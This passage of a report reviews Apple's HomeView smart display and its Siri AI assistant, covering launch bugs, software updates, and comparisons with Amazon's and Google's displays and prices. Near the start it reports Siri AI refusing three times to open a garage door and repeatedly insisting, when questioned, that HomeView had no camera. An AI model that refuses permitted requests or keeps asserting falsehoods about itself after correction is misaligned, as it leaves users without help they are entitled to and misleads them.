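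When she told Siri AI that it could see her, it answered that HomeView had no camera. She questioned this, but it repeated the mistake and advised her to unlock the door with her iPhone or Apple Watch. Apple's HomePod speakers have no camera, so the company may have given Siri AI instructions written for them, though it hasn't said so.

On another occasion, Stern's devices began answering each other. HomeView announced that it was downloading support for Siri. Her iPhone interpreted this as a question and explained how to download the Apple Support app. When she muttered that she could cry, the phone suggested talking to a friend or a professional.

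Other people had trouble with even simpler requests. Tsai collected several reports, including one by MacRumors about a forum discussion with more than a hundred posts. The German site MacTechNews described similar complaints in *HomeView*.

| Request | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open the garage door | Siri AI refused three times | Stern's video, in Slashdot |
| "What's 10 times 40?" | An answer after three minutes | Stern's video, in Slashdot |
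| Set a timer or an alarm | An error message asking for a software update, on devices that were up to date | Forum posts, in Tsai |
| Set a timer or an alarm, or add to a grocery list | Nothing about half the time, so the user turned Siri AI off | Kirk McElhearn, in Tsai |
| Play music | Nothing, or the music started on the owner's iPhone | Owners, in MacTechNews' *HomeView* |

HomeView can also make the Apple devices around it less useful. When several of them hear "Hey Siri", only one is supposed to answer. The app developer Christian Selig found that HomeView took requests meant for his other devices and then did nothing, though it recovered after a few hours. Guzmán's HomeView answered even when he was standing next to his HomePod. When Stern talked to HomeView, however, other devices in the room often responded.

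Krol, by contrast, found Siri AI much smarter than before and "genuinely useful". Snell said it sometimes worked just as advertised and at other times didn't respond or gave a wrong answer. None of these people counted successes and failures over a fixed set of requests, so their accounts don't give an error rate. McElhearn's "half the time" is a frustrated user's impression.

The evidence is clearer that Siri AI was worse than the old Siri at some basic tasks. After 24 hours with HomeView, the reviewer Dan Moren wrote that it had to become faster and more reliable at everything his HomePod mini did before he would trust it with anything else. Apple reportedly delayed the hub rather than sell it with the old Siri, but people who mostly set timers might have been better off with that version.

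### Why the verdicts differ

The reviews were so varied that people summarising them reached different conclusions. MacStories' roundup, which Tsai quotes, concluded that HomeView "looks like a winner", while Gizchina's *Apple HomeView Has a Great Screen and Weak Siri* (2026) called the reviews mixed.

Much of the difference comes from how important each reviewer considers the assistant. Wilmot doesn't mention Siri AI in her verdict or her lists of good and bad points. She judged HomeView as a family noticeboard, speaker and control panel, and it does those jobs well. Stern judged it as "the intelligent center of your home", which is close to how Apple advertises it, and by that standard a poor assistant is a serious fault. Snell agreed with Stern that Siri AI was unreliable but still wanted the device in his kitchen.

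Reviewers' experience with other displays also affected their verdicts. Snell had grown tired of slow Amazon and Google displays and of Amazon's marketing messages, so he found HomeView a clear improvement. Prospero had an Amazon display to compare it with and noticed HomeView's missing streaming apps and weaker assistant.

Even reviewers who liked HomeView noted that households with many Apple products get more from it. Krol warned that people need a newer iPhone for the full experience. Wilmot said the main drawback was its dependence on Apple's products, but she called it a "brilliant choice" for people who already use them.

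Luck probably played a part too, because some of the faults that Apple later fixed occurred only in some circumstances, such as when the owner set up a shared photo album. A reviewer who never set one up could use HomeView for a week without seeing that fault, while another lost Siri altogether on the first day.

### The promised December fix

On November 12, Apple told Stern that a December update would let HomeView open garage doors and unlock other doors by voice after recognising the person. The update would also stop Siri AI from denying that HomeView had a camera. MacRumors' *Apple Says HomeView Software Update Coming Next Month With Siri Fix* (2026) reported this the same day.

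Apple's promise covered only doors and the false answer about the camera, which was less than some headlines suggested. Apple did not mention slow responses, timers or music, but buyers hadn't yet made most of those complaints.

Opening doors by voice also makes a recognition mistake more serious. Until now, such a mistake mainly exposed personal information. The risk from face recognition is limited because a person in front of the camera is usually already inside the house. Voice is a bigger concern, since a burglar could play a recording through an open window. The risk will depend largely on whether Apple requires HomeView to detect the person's face as well as their voice. Apple has promised only that HomeView will recognise the user before opening the door.

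### Complaints in the first week

Buyers' complaints soon attracted more attention than the reviews. According to *HomeView 27.2.2* (Caruana, 2026), Macworld reported "an unusually high number of software glitches and setup problems", and one early owner called HomeView "the WORST Apple launch ever". In *HomeView problems*, Sellers (2026) confirmed that his own unit had problems and called for better quality control at Apple.

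Forum complaints make a fault look more common than it is, because people whose devices work have little reason to post. Caruana notes that several owners said theirs worked as expected, and that restarting or resetting the device fixed some faults.

A forum member reported that a senior adviser at AppleCare, Apple's support service, knew of other owners whose HomeViews failed to set timers, and that restarting the paired iPhone had fixed the problem. This suggests that at least some of the failures probably come from the connection between the two devices and not from the language model. That is mildly encouraging for owners, because Apple can usually repair a faulty connection faster than it can improve a model. But it also means that a problem with the phone can stop HomeView from doing something as simple as setting a timer.

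### Version 27.2.1, November 18

Apple released its first update after the launch on November 18, five days after HomeView went on sale. Tsai (2026), in *homeOS 27.2.1*, quotes the three repairs that Apple listed:

- Setting up a shared album on the Photos face could stop HomeView from downloading the files it needs for Siri, which left the owner without the assistant.
- Siri requests could fail if the owner had paired HomeView with an iPhone or iPad running the test version of the 27.3 software.
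- Connecting another home hub could remove HomeView from the home.

The first fix may explain why some owners kept hearing that HomeView was "downloading Siri", as Stern did. The second corrected a fault that affected only people with test software on their phones. They are much more common on Apple forums than among the general public, so this fault may have made the early complaints look more typical than they were.

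The third fault, potentially the most disruptive, could remove HomeView from a family's Apple Home setup when they added a HomePod or an Apple TV.

MacRumors' *HomeView 27.2.1 Update Fixes Siri Bugs* (2026) described the first two fixes as addressing problems users had been running into. Apple said the update contained "important bug fixes", including these three, so the update may also have fixed bugs that Apple didn't list. Apple didn't mention the refusal to set timers, the slow responses or the music that played on the wrong device.

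That day, AppleInsider published *Apple HomeView could be even more impressive with a few tweaks* (2026), based on a few weeks of use. The tester had grown to like many of HomeView's core features but wanted Apple to fix several bugs and obvious omissions.

### Version 27.2.2, December 2

Apple released the second update, HomeView 27.2.2, two weeks later, on December 2, according to AppleInsider's *HomeView 27.2.2 arrives as the smart home device's second update* (2026). Levytam's *Apple Releases HomeView Software 27.2.2* (2026) gives the build number as 24V560 for both the tabletop and wall models.

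In its notes for 27.2.2, Apple describes the update only as bug fixes and doesn't list them. Caruana found no published security fixes for it. Apple has not said whether the update helps with timers, alarms or music.

Apple's promised fix to let Siri unlock doors had apparently not arrived by December 5. Caruana points out that the notes don't mention unlocking doors, and Apple would have good reason to announce a feature it had promised publicly. The fix may come with version 27.3, which people expect in December. Until then, recognised users can unlock doors by tapping the Home app on HomeView's screen.

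There also seems to be no published retest of Siri AI on 27.2.2. Jewiss's (2026) favourable *Apple HomeView Review* appeared on December 1, a day too early to cover it. Jewiss thought the execution was flawed but the convenience was worth the high price. Owners can check for the promised fix by asking HomeView to open the garage and then asking whether it has a camera.

Caruana considers two bug-fix updates in three weeks a sign of a rough start and compares HomeView with the Vision Pro headset. Apple released two updates before the Vision Pro went on sale in 2024 and one in its first ten days. HomeView's record is almost identical, with two builds of version 27.2 before the launch and one update in its first ten days, so the number of updates is weak evidence of unusual trouble. The failures with timers and alarms are much better evidence, because people have expected cheap smart speakers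 to handle those for a decade.

### Returns, delivery times and sales

Some buyers returned HomeView within days. *Apple's buggy HomeView launch is making Google Home look good* (Keverenge, 2026) quotes one who could never finish setting it up, despite removing network software, trying another Wi-Fi access point and calling Apple Support. Another buyer praised the industrial design but planned to return HomeView because of its setup and Siri AI.

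Tom Warren of The Verge was also ready to return his after a few days. He found it "so buggy", mostly because of Siri AI, and was surprised that Apple had released it in that state. The problems were bad enough for some people to give up, but these posts don't show how many did. The complaints were mostly about software, with no sign of a widespread hardware fault.

Even so, supplies were short in early December. Orders placed on Apple's US website on December 2 had a wait of 8 to 10 weeks, according to MacRumors' *Apple's HomeView is Backordered Into February* (2026). They were therefore expected to arrive between January 27 and February 10, more than a month after Christmas. Some Apple stores still had certain colours for collection.

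MacRumors took the wait to mean that Apple had underestimated demand. That is probably at least part of the reason, since customers were still ordering after two weeks of bad publicity. But Apple may also have made very few units, because HomeView is a new kind of product for the company and memory chips were scarce that year. Apple could have had the same backlog whether it sold two hundred thousand units or two million.

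Apple has not published sales figures for HomeView. Its quarterly results combine home devices with watches and headphones, so they may not show HomeView's sales either.

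## HomeView against Amazon's and Google's home devices

*Is Apple's HomeView better than the Amazon Echo Show 8?* (Wilmot, 2026) describes Amazon's Echo Show 8 as HomeView's closest rival. The Echo costs about $100 less, has a larger screen and runs Alexa+, Amazon's rebuilt assistant. Google's Nest Hub costs a third as much as HomeView, but it is an old device running a new assistant, Gemini for Home.

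### Alexa+ and the Echo Show

Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025, tested it with customers in its Early Access programme, and opened it to everyone in the United States in February 2026. Like Siri AI, it uses large language models, some from Amazon (Nova) and others from Anthropic. People can ask follow-up questions without saying "Alexa" each time. According to Amazon (2026), Alexa+ can also complete errands such as ordering a takeaway, reserving a table or booking a ride.

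Siri AI gets personal information by searching the messages on a nearby iPhone, while Alexa+ relies more on what people tell it, send it or connect to it. For example, a parent can email Alexa+ a school timetable, and it adds the dates to the family calendar. This takes more effort but doesn't require an iPhone, and the dates should still be available when the parent's phone is at the office.

In the United States, Alexa+ comes free with Prime, Amazon's paid membership, and covers the whole household. Other people pay $19.99 a month or use a limited free text chat on the web and in the Alexa app. Alexa+ was available in thirteen countries by the end of October 2026, when it reached Japan, and Amazon plans to add more than ten in 2027. The test phase has ended only in the United States and Canada. People without Prime will eventually pay £19.99 a month in Britain and €22.99 in Germany, France,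 Italy, Spain and Austria, according to Amazon's country list.

Amazon says that tens of millions of people joined Early Access and that customers use Alexa+ more than twice as much as the old Alexa. The usage figure is hard to interpret because people who ask for early access tend to be keen users, and because people tend to go back and forth more with a conversational assistant for the same task.

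The current Echo Show 8 and the larger Echo Show 11 went on sale on November 12, 2025, a year and a day before HomeView. They cost $179.99 and $219.99 at launch, according to Futurum Group's *New Amazon Devices Signal the Expansive Market Potential of Alexa+* (2025). Amazon designed both for Alexa+, with new chips and a system called Omnisense that combines readings from several sensors so the assistant can act without being asked.

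Amazon has since raised its prices. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the Echo Show 11 had gone up overnight to $249.99 and the Echo Dot, Amazon's basic small speaker, from $49.99 to $79.99. Amazon blamed the cost of memory and storage chips, much as Apple had in June. The largest display, the Echo Show 21, rose by $100 to $499.99, according to ChannelNews' *Amazon Hikes Echo, Kindle And Fire TV Prices By Up To 60%*. The Next Web's *Amazon raised its device prices by up to 60% overnight* (2026) warned that the published price lists did not fully match. In October, Reuters listed the Echo Show 8 at $199.99, $20 more than at launch.

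The most common complaint about the Echo Show is advertising. In *I've been a smart home user for 10 years*, Bhutani (2026) found the range hard to recommend because so much of the screen was a "digital billboard". Snell had the same complaint about the Amazon display he used to own, though his criticism may not apply to the 2025 models.

### Gemini for Home and the Nest Hub

Google began replacing its old assistant with Gemini for Home in the United States on October 28, 2025. The rollout was slow, and two weeks later 89% of respondents to a reader poll by the technology site Android Authority still didn't have it. Readers tired of waiting may have been more likely to vote, but a staged release would produce a high figure anyway.

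Gemini for Home reached Australia in April 2026, and by May Google was clearing its waiting lists every day, according to Android Authority's *Gemini for Home expansion accelerates as Google clears waitlists daily* (2026). By August it was available in 20 countries, but Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features* still described it as early access in all of them, including the United States. Google's *Try the new Gemini for Home voice assistant* (2026) told Australian users that they were "a crucial part of building it". Apple calls Siri AI on HomeView a beta, so buyers of either company's devices are using an unfinished assistant.

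Google gives the basic upgrade free to people who already own its speakers and displays. This is more generous than Apple's treatment of the original HomePod mini, which will never get Siri AI. But Google charges for several of the more advanced features through a subscription called Google Home Premium. Droid Life's *Google Home Speaker Arrives Spring 2026 for $99* reported two prices:

- For $10 a month, subscribers can hold longer spoken conversations with Gemini Live, get alerts when a speaker hears a smoke alarm, and create automations by describing them.
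- For $20 a month, they can also search their cameras' video history by voice and get daily summaries of what happened at home.

Apple includes smoke alarm alerts and automations that users create by describing them, without a monthly fee. Its camera features need iCloud+, which costs much less than Google's $20 plan.

Google's newest home device is the $100 Google Home Speaker, which it had promised for spring 2026 and released in late June. Android Authority's *Forget the Google Home Speaker* argued that a new Nest Hub would have been more useful, since Gemini can do more with a screen. Tom's Guide's *These are the 3 best smart displays we've tested* still picks the second-generation Nest Hub, from 2021, as the budget choice because it can run Gemini. It has no camera, so the other person on a video call can't see the family, though some people will prefer a device without a camera in a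 bedroom.

Bhutani described the Nest Hubs as "getting long in the tooth" and had spent years with Google speakers that kept dropping out. Mike Prospero, reviewing HomeView for Tom's Guide, called Amazon's displays "the only other game in town". That overlooks the Nest Hub, but it is fair for someone who wants a recent smart display with a camera.

### The three displays compared

The table gives US list prices and the position in early December 2026, except for Google's list of countries, which dates from August.

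| | HomeView | Echo Show 8 | Nest Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $299 | $199.99 | $99.99 |
| Screen | 7 inches, square | 8.7 inches, wide | 7 inches, wide |
| Camera | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assistant | Siri AI, in beta | Alexa+ | Gemini for Home, in early access |
| Recognition of users | Face and voice, plus a nearby phone or tablet for personal content | Voice, and face if the user sets it up | Voice |
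| Accessories | Apple Home and Matter | Alexa and Matter | Google Home and Matter |
| Advertising | None on the screen | Frequent, according to Bhutani and Snell | Not a common complaint |
| Data handling | Recognises people on the device; Apple's servers should delete requests after answering | Amazon keeps recordings, and the user can review them and change how long it stores them | Google says it trains no generative AI outside Google Home on personal data |
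| Subscription | None for Siri AI; iCloud+ for some features | Free with Prime, otherwise $19.99 a month | None for the basic assistant; $10 or $20 a month for more |
| Countries | Seven, plus resellers in South Africa | Alexa+ in 13 | Gemini for Home in 20 |

Apple has the strongest privacy design of the three, at least on paper. It tries to leave nothing on its servers to review, while Amazon gives people a dashboard where they can play back Alexa's recordings. The dashboard is useful if someone wants to know why a light came on at 3 a.m., but it also means that Amazon has the recording. Google promises only not to train AI models outside Google Home on people's data, so it could still use that data to train the models inside Google Home.

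Accessory compatibility differs less among the three displays than it used to, because a new Matter bulb or plug should work with all of them. The differences are greater for older devices and for cameras. Ring cameras suit an Amazon home, and Nest cameras suit a Google one.

HomeView's dependence on the iPhone limits where Apple can sell it. Alexa+ is available in five EU countries and Gemini for Home in eleven, while HomeView is on sale in none. Amazon and Google don't need an assistant on the iPhone to make their displays useful, so the dispute over Siri AI doesn't hold them back. HomeView is available in Singapore and South Africa, where neither Alexa+ nor Gemini for Home was available according to those lists.

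### What one household would pay

Suppose a family wants a display for the kitchen, small speakers for two bedrooms and a streaming device for the television. The family already has suitable phones and pays US list prices, before tax. The Amazon column uses the Fire TV Stick 4K Max because the Apple TV is also a 4K device.

| | Apple | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | HomeView, $299 | Echo Show 8, $200 | Nest Hub, $100 |
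| Two speakers | HomePod mini 2, $298 | Echo Dot, $160 | Google Home Speaker, $200 |
| TV device | Apple TV 4K, $299 | Fire TV Stick 4K Max, $85 | Google TV Streamer, about $100 |
| **Total for the devices** | **$896** | **$445** | **About $400** |
| One year of subscriptions | iCloud+, about $12 | Alexa+, $0 with Prime or $240 without | Home Premium, $120 or $240 |
| **Total after one year** | **About $908** | **$445 or $685** | **About $520 or $640** |

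Two of these figures are less certain than the rest. The Google TV Streamer's $99.99 is its 2024 launch price, and The Straits Times reports only that streaming devices from Amazon, Google and Roku cost $200 or less. The iCloud+ figure is correct only if the cheapest plan still costs $0.99 a month, and a family with several security cameras would need a bigger plan.

Apple's devices cost about twice as much as Amazon's. HomeView accounts for less than a quarter of the $451 difference, and the Apple TV for almost half. A family that keeps its existing streaming stick would pay $237 more for Apple's display and speakers than for Amazon's. Choosing two of the better Echo Dot Max speakers, which cost $119.99 each according to iClarified's *Amazon Raises Prices on Echo, Kindle, Fire TV, and eero Devices* (2026), would raise the Amazon total to $525.

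Amazon's and Google's subscription fees slowly reduce Apple's price disadvantage. A family without Prime that pays $19.99 a month for Alexa+ will have spent as much as a family with Apple's devices after about two years. With Google's $20 plan it takes a little over two years, and with the $10 plan more than four and a half. For a family that already has Prime, Apple's devices remain more expensive than Amazon's.

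Few families have reason to pay for Alexa+ separately, because Prime includes it. At the $139 a year Amazon set in 2022, Prime costs $101 a year less than Alexa+ alone, so the $19.99 monthly fee is mainly a reason to join Prime. Amazon also told ChannelNews that it would continue its promotions, so actual prices will be lower at times, especially for Amazon's devices.

### Which assistant works best?

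Nobody seems to have published a test that gave the same list of requests to Siri AI on HomeView, Alexa+ and Gemini for Home and counted the results. The closest is Prospero's side-by-side review, which rated Siri "not as good as Alexa+".

His verdict fits other owners' trouble with timers and music. But one person's week in one house can't show how large the difference is. That week also came before both of Apple's software updates and didn't cover Google's assistant.

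A fair test would need more requests than most reviews use. If one assistant succeeds on 80% of requests and another on 90%, a tester would need about 200 requests per assistant for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. With 50 requests each, the chance is less than one in three. The tester would also have to give each assistant the same emails and calendar, connected in the way its maker recommends. Otherwise the answer to a question about Grandma's train would depend mostly on the setup.

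Amazon says Alexa users in Japan performed more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions in 12 months, over six times the roughly 410 million questions they asked. These figures are for the older Alexa, before Alexa+ reached Japan. One person can turn several lights on and off every day, so the gap doesn't mean that questions are unimportant. It does suggest that a home assistant needs to handle basic tasks such as controlling lights reliably before it takes on more advanced ones.

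### How many people use them

Amazon has by far the largest base of devices. Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon Makes Alexa+ Free for All Prime Members, Expands Access for Non-Members* (2025) gives Amazon's own count of 600 million Alexa devices worldwide in February 2025. That count is nearly two years old and isn't limited to displays, and it isn't clear how many of the devices are still plugged in. Even so, Apple would have to sell six million HomeViews to reach 1% of it.

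The best recent market share figure is still October's, which put Amazon at about two-thirds of US smart speaker owners and Apple at 7%. It is a share of people, so someone with five Echo Dots counts once. For displays alone, AppleInsider's *Apple HomeView vs Amazon Echo Show 8* says Amazon dominates the market but gives no number.

More than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping, the assistant in Amazon's store, in the year to autumn 2026, according to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026). This number is easy to confuse with the figures above, but many of those customers may not own an Echo. Google doesn't appear to have published a comparable number for Gemini for Home.

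### How each company makes money from the home

Apple makes most of its smart-home money from selling devices. That helps explain why HomeView costs $299, shows no ads and needs an iPhone or iPad, which Apple also sells. According to Herrera, technology companies also want AI in many parts of a person's day because an assistant that learns more about someone's life can be more useful. Apple's privacy design limits how much of this information the company itself can collect, so Apple has to improve the assistant without reading what people say to it.

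Amazon can afford to earn less from an Echo because it hopes the owner will spend more in its store. Andy Jassy, its chief executive, told analysts in October that US customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend 50% more per order than those who don't. The assistant may not be the cause, since people with large orders have more reason to ask for help. Jassy also argued that Amazon's assistant has an advantage over other companies' assistants because it already has a customer's past purchases, address and payment details. About a month earlier, Amazon had blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, from its site.

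PPC Land describes Alexa+ as a core benefit of Prime, alongside films and fast delivery. Amazon therefore has good reason to put the assistant on as many devices as possible, let people use it with any phone, and show offers on the kitchen screen. Its advertising revenue grew 11% in the third quarter of 2026, less than analysts had expected, so it is unlikely to remove the ads soon. But the August price rises suggest that Amazon is less willing than before to sell hardware cheaply and make its money elsewhere.

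Google relies more on subscriptions. At the launch of Gemini for Home, it announced that Home Premium was tied to its wider AI plans, AI Pro and AI Ultra. Google can also earn monthly fees from devices it doesn't make. Walmart sells a camera and a cheap video doorbell under its onn brand that work in the Google Home app, and Google says a Home Premium subscription unlocks their more advanced features. A new Nest Hub is therefore less urgent for Google than HomeView was for Apple, which may be part of the reason Google still sells a display from 2021.

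Google's Gemini deal with Apple partly offsets its loss when a family chooses HomeView over a Nest Hub.

### OpenAI's planned speaker

OpenAI is working on a home speaker that could compete with all three. Bloomberg reported in July that the company still planned to show the device in 2026 and release it in 2027 (Mendes, 2026, *OpenAI hardware timeline unchanged after Apple lawsuit*). OpenAI doesn't seem to have shown it as of early December.

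The reported design differs from HomeView in most respects. According to Android Authority, the device is battery-powered, has no screen, and is shaped like a doughnut about the size of a hockey puck. People could carry it from the kitchen to the bedroom. Engadget's *OpenAI's first device will reportedly be a 'humanlike' rechargeable speaker* says it would control smart-home devices and play audio, using a more advanced version of the model behind ChatGPT's voice mode. Fortune (2026) cites reports of moving parts that imitate human behaviour, and a source who said OpenAI had finalised the design.

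An earlier report, MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026), described a speaker with a built-in camera, priced at $200 to $300 and launching in February 2027 at the earliest. According to the report, OpenAI told staff in a presentation that the speaker would observe people and make suggestions, such as going to bed early before a morning meeting. It is unclear whether the design still includes the camera. If it does, OpenAI will have to persuade families to accept a device that watches them in order to give advice, while Apple has promised that HomeView discards what its camera captures when it recognises people.

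Judging by the phone tests, ChatGPT would give the speaker a stronger assistant than Siri AI. But OpenAI doesn't make a phone operating system, so it would have a harder time reaching the messages and apps on an iPhone. Apple's trade-secrets lawsuit is another uncertainty. Mendes (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit* that OpenAI voluntarily agreed in October not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues. The agreement doesn't stop OpenAI from releasing a speaker, but a ruling against the company could still force it to change the design.
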